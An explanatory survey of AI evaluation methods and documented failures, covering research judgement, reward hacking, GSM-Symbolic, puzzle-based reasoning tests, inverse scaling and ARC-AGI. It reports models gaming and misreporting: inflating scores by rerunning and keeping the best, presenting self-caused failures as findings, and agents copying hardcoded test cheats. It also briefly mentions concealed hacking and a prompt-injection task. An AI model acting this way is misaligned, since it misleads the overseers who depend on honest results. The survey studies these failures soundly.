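Research judgement covers choosing an experiment, interpreting its result and recognising whether the finished work is good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests this judgement with tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help.

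Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for staff work on average. Work with that score is still rejected, because somebody has to find and repair the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

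Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This result partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

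Performance depended heavily on the kind of task. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting results. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart.

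Feedback probably explains part of the difference. When a program crashes or fails a test, the model can use the result to correct a poor guess, but a cluttered chart or an experiment that cannot answer the question produces no error message.

Other tests mostly fit this explanation. The video game Slay the Spire requires a long chain of decisions but has a clear goal. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. AA-Briefcase spreads multi-week office projects across thousands of messages and files, and Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Long jobs also give small errors more chances to compound, but the contrast between these results suggests that length alone is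 not the main obstacle.

Judging ideas before any results exist is also difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. A reader objected that the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, while the models had not. Part of the 17-point gap may therefore come from this difference in procedure.

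Models can also fall short when they get feedback on their work. In the experiment that Owen and Bye describe, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique and could measure their progress throughout. After an adjustment for slower training, the better result achieved 15% of the improvement reported in a recent paper by human researchers. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still didn't fully match its result, so carrying out ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

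Progress is nevertheless quick. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects completed to a professional's standard, rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Fable 5. That comparison includes better supporting software as well as better models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. No evidence so far links models' poor research judgement to a feature that developers could not change.

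### Reward hacking

Both models in Owen and Bye's experiment also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their written records show that they recognised the scores would be misleading. Because scores vary by chance, the best of ten equally good runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap between the measured score and the intended task, is older than language models. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so any such gap can teach a model to exploit it.

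Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from each other. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, as if a test for an addition program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code fails such a test, but an agent can cheat by adding a special rule for that one sum. The instructions prohibited special rules for test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

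In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". These rates come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team file, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
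| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected all but one of 172 cheats | 34% |

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid edited only the text around the cheat. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told how acceptance worked, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such statement. But permission cannot explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats. The file also gave agents a method that passed the test, which no honest solution could do, and both influences probably contributed.

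Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The weights never changed, so most of the effect came from the text of the conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheat in each network. With no warnings from honest agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends on the task.

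Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, while GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results do not establish a lasting ranking of developers.

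The experiments gave agents tasks they could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The results do show that testing a model alone can miss a failure that occurs when copies of it work in a team. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Reward hacking remains unresolved in late 2026, partly because penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can teach them to conceal the hacking.

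| Failure | Conditions | Size in one test | Proposed cause | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor use of long inputs | Answer in the middle, or among passages on the same topic | 58% of the accuracy loss came with the first 10% of hard distractors | Competition for attention; effects of position | Persists, but varies widely between models; shorter inputs help |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Further training on new material alone | General-knowledge score fell 89%, or 11% with selective updates | Shared weights and no penalty for losing old abilities | Much reduced in experiments; unproven over years of learning |
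| Loss of plasticity | Thousands of tasks in sequence | Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% to 77% | Units that stop responding | Preventable in small networks; untested at frontier size |
| Low data efficiency | Learning language from text | About 100,000 times as many words as a child | Disputed: architecture, objective or lack of other senses | Narrowed for grammar; wide open for general understanding |
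| Weak research judgement | Open-ended work with little feedback | The best models met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria for staff work in October 2026 | Unsettled; lack of feedback and trouble carrying out ideas may both contribute | Related abilities are improving fast, but newer models still missed Epoch AI's staff standard in November |
| Reward hacking | A flawed check, especially after a cheat has passed it | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, 7% when alone | Training on imperfect measures; acceptance taken as permission; a method to copy | Unresolved; varies by model, task and team setup |

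## Measuring a failure and ruling out faults in the test

Researchers often discover a failure through a single odd answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This could be a chance slip, a failure mode, or a reasonable response to an odd question, since people rarely mention small kiwis for no reason. Researchers need a well-designed test, not just one example, to distinguish between these explanations.

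### From an odd answer to a test

A claim about a failure needs to state its conditions, because a claim like "irrelevant details confuse language models" is too vague to check. A testable version is that a named model, reasoning step by step with no tools and one attempt, solves fewer grade-school word problems when they include an added clause that does not affect the answer.

The researcher then needs many items, which usually come from a template that replaces names and numbers with variables. If Oliver picks a kiwis on Friday, b on Saturday and 2a on Sunday, the total is always 3a + b, so a program can fill in hundreds of values and calculate every correct answer. New numbers also prevent a model from repeating an answer it saw in training, a problem known as contamination.

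Each item should be paired with one that differs in only one respect, in this case the same problem without the clause about small kiwis. If the version with the clause also had larger numbers, a drop in accuracy might come from arithmetic mistakes.

People should take the same test as the model, with the same instructions and aids. If most of them also give the model's answer of 185, the question is at fault. This can also show that items are solvable. For example, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* notes that at least two people without special training solved each of that benchmark's environments.

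Kelly and colleagues found in their audit that faulty items are common. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random questions from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The marking program also needs checking, because many programs take the last number in a response as the answer and would reject a correct response such as "190 kiwis, including 5 small ones".

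The last step is to vary the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed, because a low score may reflect only one unlucky prompt. This is part of elicitation, getting a model to show what it can do. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reworded the worked solutions that came before each question, and Llama 3 8B became much less accurate and often returned an empty answer. Scoring those blanks as failures of mathematical reasoning would be a mistake.

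### How many items a test needs

A score on a limited number of items is only an estimate. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 72% to 88%.

Suppose a researcher wants to tell 80% accuracy on original questions from 70% on altered ones. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. These requirements give the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If the two versions use unrelated questions, each version needs

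n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290 items

Smaller differences need far more items. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 per version.

Pairing usually reduces the number, because it cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. Let a be the share of pairs in which the model gets only the original right, and b the share in which it gets only the altered version right. The test then needs

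n = 7.84 × [a + b − (a − b)²] ÷ (a − b)²

If a is 15% and b is 5%, the difference is still ten points, but about 150 pairs are enough. The reduction in pairs depends on how closely the two results in a pair are related. If they are unrelated, a is 24% and b is 14%, and the formula gives 290 again.

The usual check on paired results is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same result in both versions. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of whether emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, uses it in the form

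χ² = (A − B)² ÷ (A + B)

where A and B are the numbers of pairs that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If 30 pairs got worse and 10 got better, χ² is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *TEMPER* also reports bootstrap intervals. These come from drawing the same number of problems at random from the test, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times and recalculating the drop each time.

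A large number of test items can be misleading if they come from few templates, because a model that misunderstands one version of a problem will probably misunderstand the others. With m versions of each template and a correlation ρ between their results, N items give about as much information as N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, 1,000 items made from 100 templates, with ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as 180 independent items.

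Finding no difference also calls for caution. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) compared a standard prompt with a wordier one on a task that Claude mostly failed, and no item changed between right and wrong. The paper treats this as suggestive rather than conclusive. Even if 30 pairs showed no change, the true rate of change could be nearly 10%.

### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers and irrelevant clauses

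GSM-Symbolic followed much of this procedure and still led to a long argument. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school maths questions, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. For other test sets, they added relevant clauses to make the problems harder, or added an irrelevant one, as in the kiwi problem.

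| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing numbers reduced accuracy more than changing names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

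ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* challenged the statistics. At 80% accuracy, scores on sets of 100 independent questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone. A spread of 12 or 15 points is therefore unsurprising. In separate tests of each model, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

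Two of the four significant results are doubtful because they appear to be affected by copying errors. The published results list the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share one score.

The critics also found that the new questions could be harder. In the original paper's example template, the total number of toys was 62 in the GSM8K question but ranged from 100 to 500 in the new versions. They estimated that the larger numbers would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point difference is most of the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, though the estimate comes from one template.

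Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the fall in average accuracy is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. But they replied that whether a true reasoner solves a problem would not be a matter of chance, because anyone who understands the problem should solve it whatever names it uses. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. This is good evidence that the model was inconsistent, but it doesn't show that its average accuracy fell.

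Długosz and colleagues ran a better test of the fall on 20 of the open-weight models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, which uses the pairing that the earlier critics had no data for. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change before any correction for testing many models, compared with one expected by chance. The new questions did contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

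The remaining differences had no single cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that it made arithmetic errors. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral seemed to depend on patterns learned in training. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights, so these results may not apply to frontier models, but they undermine a general conclusion about language models.

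Irrelevant clauses have a much larger effect, which the earlier critics found significant for every model. The main doubt is whether the clauses are really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used new clauses because Apple had not released its own. Claude Opus 4.6 added one to each of 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable solver might think it mattered. Only 117 clauses passed as truly irrelevant. On the unfiltered set, accuracy fell by about as much as in Apple's original test. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

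Progress in AI cannot explain the difference, because the test used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the filter may have removed the clauses that mislead models. One clause that passed offers a discount for buying at least 50 anchors and states plainly that the discount doesn't apply to smaller orders. GPT-5.5 may also interpret clauses the same way as the other models, and a second AI judge kept 36% of the clauses, where the first kept 12%. Human answers to the same questions would be better evidence of which clauses are ambiguous.

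Ambiguity also does not explain every error in the original study. One question gave current prices, added that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The model o1-preview wrongly subtracted the 10%. So some 2024 models did misuse irrelevant information, though probably less often than the headline figures indicate. The three models in the newer test did not noticeably do so when the information was clearly irrelevant.

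Larger changes to the questions still lower accuracy. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of GSM8K problems. Accuracy for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and two Llama 4 models fell by 1% to 3% on the least strictly filtered variants and by 12% to 14% on the most strictly filtered. Changing a question's meaning can also make it harder, so this drop does not measure memorisation alone.

### The Illusion of Thinking

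In June 2025 several of the same Apple researchers made a broader claim using puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, known as reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each puzzle came in many sizes, and a simulator checked every move. The models made 25 attempts at each size without tools, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

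| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | From about 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 | By 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is present | 11 for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
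| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a target order | Roughly proportional to n | Completely by about 30 blocks |

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write fewer tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

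#### The token budget

The main objection was about the length of the answers. To move n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest once, and move the smaller ones back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves needed, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes ten tokens to write. The last column below shows the separately calculated chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

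| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Share of 64,000 tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | Almost zero |

No model could list a 13-disk solution within the budget, so it would be wrong to score that failure as poor reasoning. Even 12 disks might not fit, because the prompt asked models to include the full list in both their reasoning and their answer. But the budget does not explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of it.

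Lawsen's first version assumed that models write out the whole list again after every move. This made the length of the output grow with the square of the number of moves and put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models do not do this, and the corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13. Lawsen then argued that models stop early by choice, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

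This can explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that models attempting eight disks typically made their first illegal or mistaken move after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. The revised version also leaves out all puzzles above 12 disks.

#### Compounding errors

As the last column of the table shows, a small, steady error rate can cause a sudden collapse in complete solutions, even without a threshold at which reasoning stops working. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which is what a model would achieve if it got each move right 99.3% of the time. At the same rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 did collapse at nine disks.

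To test whether random token choice caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before, so random choice is not the main cause. But a model can also make mistakes when its most probable token is wrong. Shojaee and colleagues have better evidence against a steady error rate: Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. River Crossing also needs a different explanation, because models failed after about four moves of an 11-move solution. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

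The test with a supplied algorithm also doesn't always isolate the ability to carry out known steps. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave steps that lead directly to the answer. For Checker Jumping, it gave a search procedure that tries possible moves and goes back when they fail, so following it by hand still means exploring many dead ends.

#### Impossible items and unclear instructions

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some River Crossing items had no solution. The larger puzzles used a three-person boat, which cannot take more than five pairs across under the rules. Models received zero for not solving the impossible items. A short search program would have found the error before any model took the test.

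Shojaee and colleagues dropped the invalid puzzles, those with six or more pairs, and replied that models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable. Dropping the invalid puzzles doesn't affect those earlier failures.

Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder, so models may have been attempting a harder task than the one the simulator checked. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

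#### Replications and newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. This kept every answer short, but the model still succeeded less often as disks were added and began to fail at around eight. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. Output length was therefore not the only problem, though ten attempts per size are too few to locate the point of failure precisely.

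River Crossing gave the opposite result. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which allow few valid routes. The model also had little trouble with a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, and the failure at three pairs was specific to particular models.

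According to The Decoder, a team at Pfizer also objected that making models work in text alone, without programming tools, made a problem of execution look like a problem of thinking. Lawsen's test supports part of this argument. When asked for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models responded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

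Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. They are right that the program is weak evidence of planning. The same few lines solve the puzzle with three disks or 15, so the larger puzzle is no harder for a model that remembers them. But for someone who needs the puzzle solved, a model that can write and run the program does not have the limitation.

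Newer models have moved some of these limits without removing them all. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and reports evidence that complexity still limits performance. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, accuracy collapsed on tasks that involve updating alliances and rivalries, where only Claude had any success. Changing the prompt shifted its accuracy by only a few points. However, a system that splits Tower of Hanoi into single steps has completed more than a million moves.

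The Apple paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures well before they ran out of tokens, even with a correct recipe for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although the reason is still unclear. The results for River Crossing puzzles that had no solution are not valid evidence of a reasoning failure, nor are those for Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose move lists could not fit in the token budget. The remaining evidence does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because it does not show what other training, tools or newer models could do.

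### Competence, performance and help

Much of this dispute depends on the difference between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who understands multiplication may still get a ten-digit product wrong without paper. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that a difference in behaviour shows a difference in underlying ability only if both sides faced comparable constraints. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, place machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Geirhos and colleagues took the second approach by limiting how long people saw each picture.

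Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the Apple paper's puzzle results as strong evidence against language models, but it concedes that many people make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In a fair comparison, people would have to write out all 255 moves without a board or a computer. If they also failed, the models' failure would still matter to anyone who wants reliable machines, but it would not show that models lack an ability people have.

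The opposite error is to conclude that a model can do a task because it succeeds with heavy help. Each kind of help in the Tower of Hanoi tests removes part of the task.

| Test setup | What the help supplies | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, full list of moves | Nothing | The model can find a method and carry it out |
| Algorithm in the prompt | The method | The model can carry out a long procedure |
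| Current position given every few moves | A correct record of the position | The model can choose the next few moves |
| One move at a time, with the method given | The method and the record | The model can apply a rule once |
| Model writes a program and a computer runs it | Exact execution | The model knows or can work out the algorithm |

Success in the last row is useful, but the ability belongs to the model and the computer together. Giving the same help to a much weaker model is one way to measure how much the help contributes. If the weaker model also succeeds, the success probably comes mostly from the help.

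Repeated attempts are another form of help. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 25 tries (1 − 0.95²⁵). Counting that as success makes sense if a program can recognise the correct answer, as a puzzle simulator can. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the 25 answers is right.

A good elicitation study runs the same items with several levels of help and reports each result separately. *LEAD* (2026) does this with Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and includes the best strategy in every prompt. In one setup the model works through many steps in a single long response, and in another it receives only the current position and makes one move. Because the model must write both the move and the resulting position, a researcher can tell whether it chose the wrong move or updated the position incorrectly.

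## Testing whether a failure shrinks with scale and newer models

A fair test shows what one model does under one set of conditions. To find out whether the failure is likely to last, researchers run the same test on larger and newer models and plot the results. It is easy to read too much into these plots.

### Drawing the curve

The cleanest comparison uses a single model family, a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The results are plotted with the error rate on the vertical axis and the number of weights or the computing power used in training on the horizontal axis, where each mark is usually ten times the one before. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, chose computing power because it tracks performance better, but they warn that it can mislead in comparisons between families, which balance model size and data differently.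 The comparison requires the same questions, prompt and tools for every model, and the plot should mark the error rate that guessing would give.

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the last, have error rates of 40%, 20% and 10%. The failure shrinks with scale over that range, halving with each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, reaching 1% would take about 3.3 more tenfold increases, or roughly 2,000 times the computing power of the largest model. A failure can therefore shrink with scale and still be too expensive for any developer to remove by scale alone.

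A flat line can mean that scale made no difference over the range tested, with that data and training method, or it can be a product of the scoring. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 70% raises the overall score only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks flat on most plots. Raising it to 95% brings the score to 60%. Plotting accuracy per step would have shown the earlier progress. A rising failure rate often points to the data or the objective, because scale makes a model better at whatever training rewards.

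Trends across successive releases from several developers require more caution, because new models differ from old ones in data, post-training and often architecture as well as size. Such trends show whether a failure persists, but not which of these changes removed it.

### When larger models do worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which errors increase with scale. They tested the entries on models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, including private models that contestants could not tune their tasks to. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse, even though larger models in these families predict text better.

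The team proposed four causes.

| Proposed cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of training text | Memo Trap: finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; does it follow that he has no pet? | Reject the valid conclusion |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | NeQA: is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Choose "dog" |
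| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judge the bet by its outcome |

In the Modus Tollens task, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without any logic. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect a change in the tendency to answer "Yes" rather than worse reasoning.

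The third cause explains how a curve can turn around. In a two-option question like the one about beagles, let k be the chance that a model can answer the version without "not", and n the chance that it then takes the "not" into account. If it guesses whenever it lacks the knowledge, then

accuracy = ½(1 − k) + k × n

In an invented example, a small model with k = 0 scores 50%, a medium one with k = 0.8 and n = 0.1 scores 18%, and a large one with k = 0.95 and n = 0.9 scores 88%. Accuracy can therefore fall and then recover while both underlying abilities improve throughout.

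Many of the prize tasks followed this pattern. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the curves for those last four tasks flat or U-shaped. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size solved the Modus Tollens task almost perfectly.

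The recovery was only partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 solved Modus Tollens but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. On a prompt injection task, in which a text contains instructions that the model should ignore, models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to follow the ones they should have ignored. Since trends can reverse in either direction, a curve is good evidence about the sizes tested but only weak evidence about larger ones.

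Inverse scaling still appears in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones from the same family. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The very large effect that the paper reports is probably an overestimate, because it was measured on the same problems that were selected for showing it.

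### When longer reasoning does worse

Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers, by letting it write a longer chain of thought. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which this lowers accuracy. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning.

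The effect of longer reasoning sometimes depended on how the experiment varied the length. In one version, the prompt told models how much to reason. In the other, models chose for themselves, and the researchers compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own length, its accuracy with five distracting statements fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop when the prompt set the length. A model that is already confused may write more, so the confusion may cause the length. Results on logic-grid puzzles fit this explanation, because Claude Opus 4 did worse on its longer answers but improved when told to reason for longer. Its errors about fruit appeared in both versions, so they are better evidence that extra reasoning itself can do harm.

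The effect also depends on the task and on training. Longer reasoning did not hurt accuracy on standard arithmetic tests and had little effect on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. For models that process sound, *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding good reasoning steps as well as correct answers turned losses from longer reasoning into gains, so longer reasoning was not inherently harmful in those models.

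### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can solve puzzles unlike those it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any system stayed around 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Scores can therefore rise sharply with one kind of scaling even if they barely changed with another.

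ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player must work out the goal and the controls.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025); 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
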